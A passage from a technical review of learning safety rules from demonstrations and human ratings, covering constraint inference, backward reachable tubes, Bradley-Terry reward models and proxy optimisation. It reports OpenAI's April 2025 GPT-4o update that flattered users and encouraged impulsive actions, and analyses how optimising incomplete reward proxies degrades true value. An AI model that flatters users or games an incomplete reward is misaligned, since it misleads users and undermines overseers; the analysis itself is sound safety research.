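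Another solution is to record the same people in settings where the same actions have different effects, such as dry and icy roads. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments guarantee that the learned reward transfers, even if it remains partly ambiguous.

### Only the edge of an unsafe area

Suppose the engineers know the reward exactly and the demonstrators are perfect. There is still a limit on which states an algorithm can prove to be unsafe. Chou and colleagues proved that if a machine moves at most $\Delta x$ in one step, then every provably unsafe state lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the unsafe area $A$:

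$$A_{\text{provable}}\subseteq\{x\in A:\ \text{distance from } x \text{ to the edge of } A\le\Delta x\}$$

The algorithm's evidence consists of whole routes. If a route would have earned more than the demonstrator's, it must enter the unsafe area somewhere, but this doesn't show where. To prove that a particular state is unsafe, the algorithm needs such a route on which every other state is known to be safe. The state just before the unsafe one is then safe, so the unsafe one is at most one step inside the edge of the unsafe area.

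If a robot moves at most half a metre per step and must avoid a round wet patch with a radius of 2 metres, the algorithm can prove at most the outer half-metre of the patch unsafe, or 44% of its area. This hardly matters for the same robot, which can't reach the middle without first landing in the outer ring. But a faster robot that covers a metre between checks could cross the ring without being detected there.

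The algorithm usually can't prove even the whole ring. If the reward favours short routes, there is often no shortcut that clips just one square along a straight edge. Machines that can't move freely also have fewer alternative routes, so the algorithm learns less from their demonstrations. If only one sequence of controls reaches the goal, it learns nothing from a demonstration about what the demonstrator was avoiding.

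Chou and colleagues illustrated this on a grid of 25 squares with a U-shaped unsafe area. Before any demonstrations, there were about 34 million possible unsafe areas. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256, and ruling out those that allowed a shorter route than the one demonstrated left 3. These 3 differed in only two squares. Every shortcut that avoided the other unsafe squares went through both of these squares or neither, so no further task on this grid could have distinguished the 3 areas.

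Extra assumptions help a lot. When the researchers assumed that neighbouring squares tend to be alike, they recovered another U-shaped area without error. In another test, a robot had to avoid ground so steep that it would slip. The engineers specified that the constraint concerned the slope, and the algorithm found the exact limit from one demonstration. This works well when someone knows which feature matters, but it would not have helped if the real danger had been loose gravel.

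### Values and mistakes

All these results assume that the demonstrators are good at getting what they want, or at least that we know how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe behaviour $\pi$ as the output of a *planner* $p$, which turns a person's reward $R$ into actions, mistakes included:

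$$\pi=p(R)$$

We observe only the behaviour $\pi$. Any reward is compatible with it, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$. So even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour does not rule out any account of what they want.

The usual response to such a problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes things worse, because the simplest explanations of the warehouse recordings include these:

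- The operators want nothing and are following a fixed routine.
- They want to do exactly what they do and are perfect at it.
- They want to do the opposite and are perfectly bad at it.

Some explanations of a person's behaviour need little more than a description of that behaviour. A realistic account is more complicated because it also has to include how strong each of the person's biases is, and in which situations. Reversing both the reward and the planner in that account, so that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and reliably fails to get it, adds almost nothing to its length. The claim that realistic accounts are more complicated is a conjecture, though it is supported by evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational.

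Nobody would believe that the operators want to soak the robot but keep failing. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we reject this idea because of what we already assume about people. They call such beliefs *normative assumptions* and think people must share some of them, since we often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

The same demonstrations can fit different intentions. Suppose a driver rolls through 199 out of 200 stop signs. She may not care about stopping, or she may mean to stop but be careless. A car that is supposed to do what she wants should roll through in the first case and stop in the second.

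There are several replies, and all of them add assumptions about people. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to optimal or that we know what the person wants in some of the tasks. They then trained a neural network to plan like simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness, and used it to infer rewards. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than a standard algorithm, and the harm from this outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses cases with known rewards to learn how people turn rewards into behaviour.

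A weaker assumption is that people improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose mistakes become negligible on average over time. Such a person's behaviour reveals their favourite action in each state but nothing general about the others, so we couldn't tell whether the second-best action was slightly slower or fatal. Assuming that people choose better actions exponentially more often allows much stronger conclusions. But as the paper points out, nobody fits that model exactly, because they would have to estimate perfectly what each action is worth.

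Mistakes can even be informative if we know what kind they are. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), there are two prizes near a hole. A rational person stays away from both, so we can't tell from their behaviour which is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so we can tell which it is.

Constraint inference already relies on one of Shah and colleagues' assumptions, since the engineers enter the reward for each task. That rules out the operators who secretly want to soak the robot. But we still can't tell whether an operator avoids an aisle because of a rule, out of habit, or because she wrongly believes it's blocked. Someone has to ask her, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) explores how a robot could do so.

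### The point of no return

Even with a known reward and a flawless demonstrator, a learned constraint may not describe what the demonstrator was trying to avoid. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the example of someone driving through a forest who wants to avoid hitting trees. The algorithm learns where a crash has become unavoidable rather than where the trees are.

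The *failure set* $F$ contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The *backward reachable tube* $B$ contains those states and every state from which no action by the machine is guaranteed to avoid them. A car moving at high speed towards a tree one metre away is in $B$ but not yet in $F$. The size of $B$ depends on the machine's brakes and steering, and on disturbances such as wind.

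Qadri and colleagues first proved a lemma: the best policies that stay out of $F$ are exactly the best policies that stay out of $B$. The proof has two steps:

1. A policy that never enters $F$ can never enter $B$ either, because from $B$ it would end up in $F$.
2. A policy that never enters $B$ never enters $F$, because $F$ is part of $B$.

Both rules therefore allow the same policies, so the best policies are the same under both. A perfect driver who thinks only about trees will leave the same recordings as a perfect driver who thinks about stopping distances. The same argument applies to any rule in between, which forbids all of $F$ and some of the rest of $B$.

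The lemma shows that the data can't distinguish these rules. The main theorem identifies which one the algorithm picks, using a simplified version of the game from Kim and colleagues. The algorithm starts with no constraint and trains a policy to earn reward while acting somewhat randomly, so that it visits every state at least occasionally. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the states visited by this policy from those visited by the expert. With $\rho(s)$ for how often each of them visits state $s$, the best classifier gives each state the cost

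$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

The expert never enters $B$ but visits every other state at least occasionally, so the cost is infinite in $B$ and finite elsewhere. If the algorithm forbids the states with infinite cost, it forbids exactly $B$ after a single round.

This requires the expert to visit every state from which it could stay safe, which real demonstrators won't do. Any safe state they miss gets an infinite cost too. Demonstrations of many tasks help, because only the combined recordings need to cover the safe states. The theorem therefore describes the best case, in which the learned constraint's only error is that it contains the tube instead of the failure set.

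Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car driving around a circular obstacle while disturbances pushed it off course. One version of the car was agile, and the other had less than half its range of control over speed and turning. An expert program that knew the obstacle's location provided about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They ran the full algorithm from Kim and colleagues on each car's demonstrations and separately calculated the true tubes with a standard numerical method.

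The less agile car had a larger tube, and the constraint learned from its recordings was larger too. Both learned constraints resembled the corresponding tubes, and the researchers attribute the errors to places the demonstrations hadn't covered. The agile car could avoid the obstacle almost at the last moment, so its tube was nearly the same as the obstacle itself. The researchers think others had assumed that constraint inference recovers the failure set because they mostly tested it on agile machines.

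One simple simulated car is limited evidence, but the proof carries most of the weight here.

### A car and a truck

Braking shows how this affects moving a learned rule from one machine to another. A wall stands across a straight road, and the failure set is hitting the wall. A vehicle with speed $v$ and braking deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, ignoring reaction time. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres, while a truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50.

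Suppose an algorithm learns each vehicle's tube perfectly from its own recordings. This is what happens at 20 m/s:

| Distance to wall | Can the car stop? | Can the truck stop? | Car's rule | Truck's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Yes | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| 40 m | Yes | No | Allows | Forbids |
| 26 m | Yes | No | Allows | Forbids |
| 20 m | No | No | Forbids | Forbids |

If the car uses the truck's rule, it has to stay 50 metres away when 25 would be enough. At 30 metres from the wall, the rule would limit it to 15.5 m/s, though it could safely travel at 21.9 m/s. This over-restriction wastes time but doesn't cause a crash here.

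Using the car's rule in the truck can be more dangerous, depending on how the truck uses it. Suppose a safety monitor checks only the present state. When the truck is 26 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, the monitor reports no violation, because a car could still stop. Even if the truck then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall at almost 14 m/s, or 50 km/h.

A planner that looks ahead can use the same rule safely. Before the truck gets within 50 metres, the planner predicts where each possible course leads, and it brakes while the truck can still avoid the states that the car's rule forbids. This works only if the planner has an accurate model of the truck's braking and looks about five seconds ahead, which is how long the truck takes to stop. A planner that looks only two seconds ahead would brake too late.

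Qadri and colleagues derive similar conclusions for machines in general, but they ran no transfer experiments. A rule from a less agile machine makes a more agile one too cautious. A rule from a machine so agile that its tube equals the failure set works well in any other machine that plans ahead. They also say that a rule from a moderately agile machine makes a less agile one too cautious, but this doesn't follow from their assumption that the less agile machine's tube contains the other's. If the less agile machine is bound to enter the other's tube, it is also bound to fail, so a planner that avoids such states excludes no safe ones. For example, the truck's planner, using the car's rule, starts braking at 50 metres and no earlier.

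The same problem arises without a second vehicle. On a wet road, the truck might brake at only 2.5 m/s² and need 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A rule learned from dry-weather recordings would allow it to drive at that speed when it was 60 metres from the wall.

### Getting back to the failure set

A rule against hitting the wall would be right for both vehicles in any weather, as long as a planner worked out the braking. Qadri and colleagues suggest recording several machines and forbidding only the states that every machine's learned constraint forbids. They haven't tested this, and the result can't be smaller than the tube of the most agile machine. With the car and the truck, the result would be the car's rule.

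They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on how the machine moves. If the rule can depend on position but not on speed, one recording of a car creeping up to the wall shows that the positions along the way are allowed, and the forbidden area shrinks to roughly the wall. Anwar and colleagues did something similar with the Ant's constraint before applying it to the circling robot. But a rule about position is useless as a check on the current state, because the car doesn't violate it until it hits the wall.

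Calculating the tube is normally hard and requires someone to specify the failure set first, so being able to approximate it from safe recordings is useful. For the machine that made the recordings, in the same conditions, the tube also provides a warning early enough to act on.

### Which limits matter in practice

A change of machine or road surface probably causes the most serious trouble, because it happens all the time and can make a correct rule dangerous. Brakes wear, loads change and companies replace their vehicles. Engineers can handle such changes if they know how the new machine moves and have a planner that looks far enough ahead. Recognizing that the learned rule contains a stopping distance is a large part of the solution.

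The ambiguity between reward and constraint matters whenever engineers have to guess the reward, as they usually do with human demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the exact reward with a learned estimate and violations rose sharply. It helps to assume limits on what the task reward can depend on, and engineers can often justify that assumption. For a delivery, the reward seldom needs to include much besides the destination and the deadline.

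The limit on which states can be proved unsafe matters less, at least for a robot like the one that made the recordings. Most methods don't require proof anyway, and fill in the middle of an unsafe area by assuming that it resembles the edge.

The impossibility result on values and mistakes is the most general of these limits, but it rarely matters in its extreme form, because we can reasonably assume that skilled operators are good at familiar work. That assumption is much weaker for rare dangers. An operator who has never seen a fire in the warehouse may misjudge how quickly people would need the exit, and recording more operators who make the same mistake would not correct it.

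## Learning safety from comparisons and ratings

The warehouse managers can also teach the robot about the fire exit by showing people two video clips, one of the robot parked in the doorway and one of it parked beside the door, and asking which is better. No skilled operator would demonstrate blocking an exit, but anyone can say that it is worse than leaving it clear. The algorithm also doesn't need to be given the reward, because people judge the behaviour directly. However, someone still has to think of including a clip of a blocked exit.

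Developers of language models rely heavily on such comparisons because choosing the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

### From choices to scores

The standard way to turn choices into numbers is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each behaviour a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

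$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If the scores are equal, raters choose A half the time. If A scores 1 point more, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points more, 95%. This is the exponential rule that Scobee and Sastry used for routes, applied to only two options. Under this rule, if raters choose A with frequency $p$, A's score exceeds the other's by $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$.

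A *reward model* is usually a neural network that produces these scores. Training adjusts it to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum\Big[\mu\log P(A\succ B)+(1-\mu)\log P(B\succ A)\Big]$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. Each comparison pushes the gap up or down in proportion to $\mu-P(A\succ B)$. If the model gave A a 60% chance and the rater chose A, the push is 0.4. If the model was already 99% sure, the push is only 0.01. Developers then train a policy to earn high scores.

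To learn a constraint, researchers can ask raters which behaviour is more harmful and fit a cost in the same way. But comparisons determine only the differences between costs. Adding 50 to every cost would leave the predicted probabilities of the raters' answers unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show where the limit between safe and unsafe lies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to also ask raters whether each run is safe. The algorithm treats the answer as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is set at zero.

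### A disaster in one run out of a hundred

Suppose plan A has a 1% chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing, while plan B always costs 0.9. Plan A costs 1 on average, so it is slightly worse. But a rater who watches one clip of each plan and prefers the lower cost will choose A 99% of the time. The fitted gap is

$$r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01}\approx 4.6$$

in favour of the plan with the higher expected cost. Collecting more ratings would only make the 4.6 more precise. The gap would also be the same if the disaster cost a million, because the rater would still choose A whenever the disaster didn't happen.

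This calculation gives each plan a single score. A model that scores each clip by what happens in it can learn that the disaster is the worst clip but learns little about how much worse it is. Suppose the model assigns a cost of 0 to a clean run of plan A, 3 to a run of plan B and 6 to the disaster. These costs rank the clips correctly, but they rank the plans incorrectly. Plan A ends in disaster in 1 of 100 runs, so its average cost is 0.06, while plan B's is 3. To rank the plans correctly, the model would have to give the disaster more than 100 times plan B's cost. Votes from raters who always choose the clip with the lower cost can't establish that ratio, because they would be the same whether the disaster's cost was 6 or 6 million.

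Raters could compare batches of 100 runs instead. A batch from plan A contains at least one disaster 63% of the time, which brings its total cost to at least 100, compared with 90 for a batch from plan B. The raters would therefore choose B 63% of the time, and the fitted gap would be about 0.55 in B's favour. But few people will watch 200 clips to make one comparison, and a one-in-a-million disaster would require far larger batches.

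### Adding a dead zone

Li and colleagues found a similar underestimate in simulated robots. Most runs had a low safety cost, but a robot that hits one obstacle is likely to hit others soon afterwards, so a few runs had a very high one. The standard model learned a much more symmetric distribution of costs, which made the average too low. A policy could then satisfy the learned constraint while breaking the true one.

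Their remedy is a *dead zone* above the limit. Standard training is satisfied, more or less, once an unsafe run has a learned cost $\hat C$ above zero. The new method aims for a cost above some margin $\delta$, by changing the loss for each unsafe run from $-\log\sigma(\hat C)$ to

$$-\log\sigma(\hat C-\delta)$$

If an unsafe run has a learned cost of 1, the standard loss pushes that cost up with a strength of 0.27. Setting $\delta=1$ increases the strength to 0.50, so unsafe runs end up with learned costs further above the limit, which raises the average.

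The researchers tested this on six tasks with simulated robots. A program that knew the true costs stood in for the raters and answered 20,000 queries per task, 2,000 of them while the policy was training. The table shows the average true cost per run, which counts collisions or steps above a speed limit.

| Task | Limit | Trained on the true cost | Standard Bradley-Terry | With the dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
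| Half-Cheetah: run | 5 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Walker: run | 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Humanoid: run | 5 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push an object | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Press buttons | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

With the standard model, costs exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks, by up to 35%. The dead zone kept the cost below the limit on all six but reduced the reward somewhat. It also kept two simulated cars within their limits, while the standard model again exceeded them. In a preliminary test on a small language model, the dead zone had a win rate of 82% for harmlessness, compared with 77% for the standard method, as judged by another language model.

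Checking how well a cost model predicts the labels wouldn't have revealed the problem. On the button task, the standard model was slightly more accurate than the one with the dead zone (82% against 80%), but the policy trained on the standard model exceeded the limit by 27%.

The dead zone can be too small or too large. On the goal task, a margin of 0.1 left the cost at 27.5, while a margin of 2 reduced it to 16.5 but also lowered the reward. The full method adjusts the margin during training so that the share of runs the model classifies as unsafe matches the share raters label unsafe. Without this adjustment and the other updates from fresh labels, the cost was 22.7 on the goal task and 37.5 on the pushing task, both over the limit.

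Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives every unsafe run a higher learned cost than standard training would after the same number of steps. This shows that the costs move in the right direction, but they could still be too low or too high. The margin is the same for a scrape as for a fatal collision, because both are labeled "unsafe". In the main tests, the simulated raters made no mistakes. When the researchers corrupted 30% of the labels on the goal task, the distribution of learned costs was no closer to the truth than the standard model's.

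### Harms that raters overlook

A rater with only a minute to judge a language model's answer may miss a dangerous error if the answer is fluent and confident, whereas a crash is obvious. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that votes split evenly both when two answers are about equally good and when one is much worse but the difference is hard to see. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a tie.

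Xing represents this by writing the log-odds of a rater's choice as

$$\ln\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}=\eta+\beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better A would seem to the rater after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much of that difference the rater picks up, and $\eta$ is the effect of superficial features such as length or a confident tone. Suppose a careful answer is better than a dangerous one by 4, but raters pick up only a twentieth of the difference. With no superficial effects, they choose the careful answer 55% of the time, and the fitted gap is 0.2. If the dangerous answer also sounds more confident, and this is worth 0.5, they choose the careful answer only 43% of the time. The reward model then gives the dangerous answer the higher score. It has learned that confidence is good, which is a distortion.

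More votes can't separate these effects, because the votes depend only on the sum $\eta+\beta\Delta$. Even when there are no superficial effects and $\beta$ is known, halving $\beta$ roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to show which answer is better.

The fitted ranking can be wrong even if most raters are right on each comparison. In an example of Xing's, A is better than B, and B is better than C. A might be sound advice, B advice with a hidden danger, and C advice with an obvious one. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C, the best-fitting scores put B first. B's large margin over C raises its score, and the model cannot represent the fact that most raters still prefer A to B.

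Real votes show signs of such inconsistency. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. No single score per model could explain the votes, because cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance. The effect is small, and it weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. Uneven attention could explain it, but so could the mix of voters and questions.

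In another dataset, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and the most sensitive person responded six times as strongly to the same difference as the least sensitive. People also took longer when the bars were almost equally close to the target, averaging 2.2 seconds compared with 1.4 for the largest difference. Xing suggests recording response times, which could help distinguish a close call from a difference that raters can't resolve. This might not help with harms that raters miss altogether, since someone who hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to slow down.

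### What people vote for

Raters may also notice a risk and vote for the riskier answer anyway. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to break answers down into recognisable features and find which ones predict people's choices. Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of what less transparent models could predict. Users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tended to vote against refusals, which Movva and colleagues describe as a potentially unsafe preference.

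A refusal disappoints the person who asked, and that person casts the vote, while anyone the answer might harm doesn't vote. Some votes against refusals are surely right, because language models also refuse harmless requests. But a reward model trained on all these votes could learn to score refusals low in general, and the policy trained on it would then help with requests it should refuse.

The preferences a reward model learns also depend on whom the developers ask. Reddit users liked informality and jokes, while the raters in two collections of chatbot conversations disliked them. An earlier study of six datasets, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* (2025), found that only five to ten simple concepts accounted for much of the preference signal. One of these concepts is formatting an answer in several paragraphs with headings, which does not show whether the advice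 is safe.

OpenAI experienced this directly in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

The update added a reward based on whether users gave answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. It explains that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who is told that their plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up, and if the plan later fails,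 the rating won't reflect that.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged such flattery, but the ratings left this requirement out and OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't test for it. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though this trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the training and so had the same bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were good.

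The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and it doesn't report results from a version trained without the new reward. It describes its explanation as an early assessment.

### When the crowd agrees about safety

Although these cases make ratings look like a poor source of safety rules, Lin and Brown (2026) argue in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that ratings can contain a lot of safety information even when nobody asked about safety. One passenger may want a fast ride and another a smooth one, but neither wants to crash. An algorithm could learn that shared preference from their ratings.

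Lin and Brown assume that each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared penalty of $K$ for every unsafe step. If a run has $L$ steps and the personal reward is never more than $m$ or less than $-m$ per step, an unsafe run can beat a safe one by at most $2Lm$ in personal reward. So if

$$K>2Lm$$

everyone prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. With 50 steps and a personal reward of at most 1 per step, $K$ has to be more than 100. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on unlimited votes from such a crowd will then score every safe run above every unsafe run.

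The personal part of the scores causes trouble when engineers reuse them for a new task. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the votes (the threshold is always more than half), the learned ranking matches that group's ranking exactly. A robot trained on the new task's reward plus these scores will be pulled towards what the majority wanted.

They therefore sort raters into types according to their votes and learn a way of behaving, or *skill*, for each type, rather than adding the scores to the new reward. They then train a policy to do the new task by choosing among the skills at each step. If every skill is safe, the combination should be safe too. The table gives averages over six simulated environments with several tasks each. Rewards are scaled so that a method that knew the true safety cost scores 1, and costs are scaled so that a robot that pursued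 only the new task's reward scores 1.

| Method | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true safety cost | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| New task's reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| New reward and crowd's scores, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills learned through a reward model | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills learned directly from votes | 0.92 | 0.02 |

So even the simple combination removed about 95% of the safety cost. Using skills mainly helped by giving up less reward and by reducing the effect of uneven numbers of votes from different groups. When one group supplied ten times as many votes as the others, average reward and cost got worse by less than 0.02 with skills and by at least 0.1 with combined scores. In a very small language test, with one question and three categories of answer, a program that used skills never chose a harmful answer and earned a reward of 0.75. A program that ignored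 safety earned 0.95 but had a safety cost of 0.24.

This is good evidence that a system can learn an unstated safety rule from ratings, provided that raters agree on the rule and care about it far more than anything else. The raters in the experiments were simulated and all had the same list of unsafe states, so their agreement was guaranteed. When Lin and Brown flipped some votes at random, the safety cost rose. The votes against refusals suggest that real people don't always put safety so far ahead of getting what they asked for.

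The fitted score doesn't show whether people disagree about what is safe. If 60% of raters think a shortcut is safe and like it, and 40% think it is dangerous, the shortcut scores 0.41 higher than the detour. It would get the same score if every rater only slightly preferred it. The managers would want to know which is the case, particularly if the 40% are the people who work beside the robot.

### Asking raters for their reasons

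In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) asked people to give a reason for each preference in a car-racing game. The car had to cover as much track as possible and stay off the grass.

The researchers first trained a simulator on 600 recorded games. A person then drove in this learned simulator for about five minutes, sometimes going onto the grass on purpose, so that the comparisons would include unsafe driving without risking a real car. The researchers drew 500 pairs of short clips from these drives. The rater said whether each clip in a pair was safe, and chose the better one only if both were. If just one clip was safe, the label $\mu$ for preferring it was 1. If both were safe, the label for the better one was 0.75. A planner then drove the car using the learned scores.

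The car trained with reasons slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences. It also covered less track than a car trained on preferences that allowed ties. Giving preferences with reasons took about 66 minutes for the whole set, compared with 59 for plain preferences.

Results were more mixed when the researchers added potholes and other cars. With potholes alone, giving safety reasons more weight than other reasons reduced both kinds of violation. With both potholes and cars, the same weighting reduced collisions but led to more driving on grass and over potholes. When the researchers gave less weight to collisions, the car hit more potholes because other cars pushed it into them.

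Kazantzidis and colleagues also offer a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons "prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives". Their proof is that the label for a safety comparison, 1, is further from 0.5 than the label for any other comparison, 0.75. When the model is undecided, a safety comparison therefore pushes the scores with a strength of 0.5, and any other comparison with a strength of 0.25.

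This is a reasonable explanation of how training begins, but it doesn't prove the theorem. Once the model gives the preferred clip a probability above 87.5%, the label of 0.75 pushes harder than the label of 1, and it pushes toward a smaller gap. The proof also doesn't define "prioritise". A stronger push on some comparisons doesn't guarantee that the finished model will rank every safe drive above every unsafe one, because there may be too few safety comparisons, or the car may meet a hazard that none of them included.

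A narrower claim does hold: the reasons weaken the other preferences and leave the safety ones as strong as before. Training on a label of 1 pushes the gap to be as large as possible, while training on a label of 0.75 pushes it only to $\ln 3\approx 1.1$. Plain preferences use a label of 1 for everything. The weakening would explain why the car gave up some performance. But training stops at a finite gap. If it stops at 4.6 for safety, five stretches of faster driving worth 1.1 each add up to 5.5, and a planner that looks far enough ahead could drive across the grass to get them. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

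The method depends on raters answering the safety questions correctly. Corrupting 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips did limited damage. When the researchers corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the car tolerated error rates of up to 10% to some extent, but its driving became unsafe above 15%.

To measure how often people disagree, a second person labeled all 600 pairs in a larger set. When both people answered, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs involving unsafe driving and 23% of the others. The 2% somewhat understates disagreement, because raters could skip unclear pairs. Both skipped 172 pairs and one of them skipped another 38, so they gave the same answer on only 60% of the full set. Many of the pairs they skipped or disagreed on were borderline cases, such as a car that veers towards the grass and quickly corrects itself. The car trained on the second person's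 answers also stayed off the grass, but it drove close to the edge slightly more often, probably because that person had counted most borderline clips as safe.

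## What happens when a system optimises an incomplete rule

A safety rule learned from demonstrations or ratings will usually omit something that people wanted. Even a small omission can do a lot of harm, because training selects for whatever scores best, and the easiest way to raise the score is often to sacrifice something the score doesn't measure. A rule that covers nine requirements out of ten may therefore provide much less than nine-tenths of the safety.

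### Twelve units of effort

Suppose warehouse managers want a robot that is fast, keeps clear of people and runs quietly enough for staff to hear the forklifts. Its designers have 12 units of effort to divide among these qualities. Each quality is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, so the first unit adds more value than the tenth. Nobody thought to rate the noise, so the robot's training uses a *proxy*, a stand-in for true value, that counts only speed and clearance.

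| Speed, clearance, quiet | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

At first the proxy is a good guide, because the robot has more quiet than it needs and both columns rise. After the even split, each unit taken from quiet does more harm than good. The proxy keeps rising anyway, and the finished robot is worse than the one the designers started with.

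The loss stops at 4.90 because no quality can be worth less than zero. If each quality is instead worth the logarithm of the effort spent on it, the loss has no limit. Cutting the effort spent on quiet from 0.1 units to 0.01 then raises the proxy by 0.015 and lowers true value by about 2.3. The next tenfold cut lowers true value by about the same amount and raises the proxy even less. Logarithms suit qualities whose complete absence would ruin everything else, such as a usable fire exit.

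### The theorem and its assumptions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that this happens quite generally. Their model makes five assumptions:

- People care about several attributes of the world, and more of any one is better if the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
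- The proxy rises with each attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one.
- The robot eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

The first result is that if the robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level there. The proof is that if any quiet were left, the robot could give up a little of it, put the freed effort into speed and score higher, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

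The second result is that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives true value down to any level, however low, under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worse than any level we name. (Formally, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ must be compact for every $u$.) Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The logarithm example meets the first condition if we treat the logarithms as the attributes, since they can fall forever.

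Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement quality, it ends with 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Whichever two attributes the system optimised, true value ended below its starting point.

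The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first result but objects to the second. That result shows that optimisation would be disastrous if omitted attributes could fall far enough, but they might not be able to. For example, a robot that barely moves starts with all 12 units on quiet. This allocation is worth 3.46 under the square-root rule, and optimising the incomplete proxy raises the value to 4.90. The condition that attributes can fall far enough also excludes any true value that has a worst possible level, although proxies can fail in those cases too.

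Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted quality start above its minimum, and that every attainable state with that quality at its minimum be worse than the starting state. The first result then implies that the robot ends up worse than it began. A robot with no quiet can be worth at most 4.90, so the one that started at 5.66 must lose value and the one that started at 3.46 must gain it. This condition is more useful in practice because managers can ask whether losing a given quality entirely would leave them worse off than today, as losing a usable fire exit clearly would.

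Both versions describe only where optimisation ends, without saying how soon it gets there.

### Accurate on average and wrong where it matters

A proxy can also include everything people care about but get some of it wrong. Engineers usually test a reward model by its average error on examples kept back from training. What they need to know is the *regret*, which is how much true value they lose by using the policy trained on the model instead of the best possible policy. A low average error doesn't guarantee low regret, as this construction shows:

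1. Choose a harmful behaviour that makes up one in 10,000 of the examples, such as squeezing past a person at full speed. Its true value is −10.
2. Let the reward model be exactly right about everything else, where the best behaviour is worth 1, but give the harmful behaviour a score of 2.
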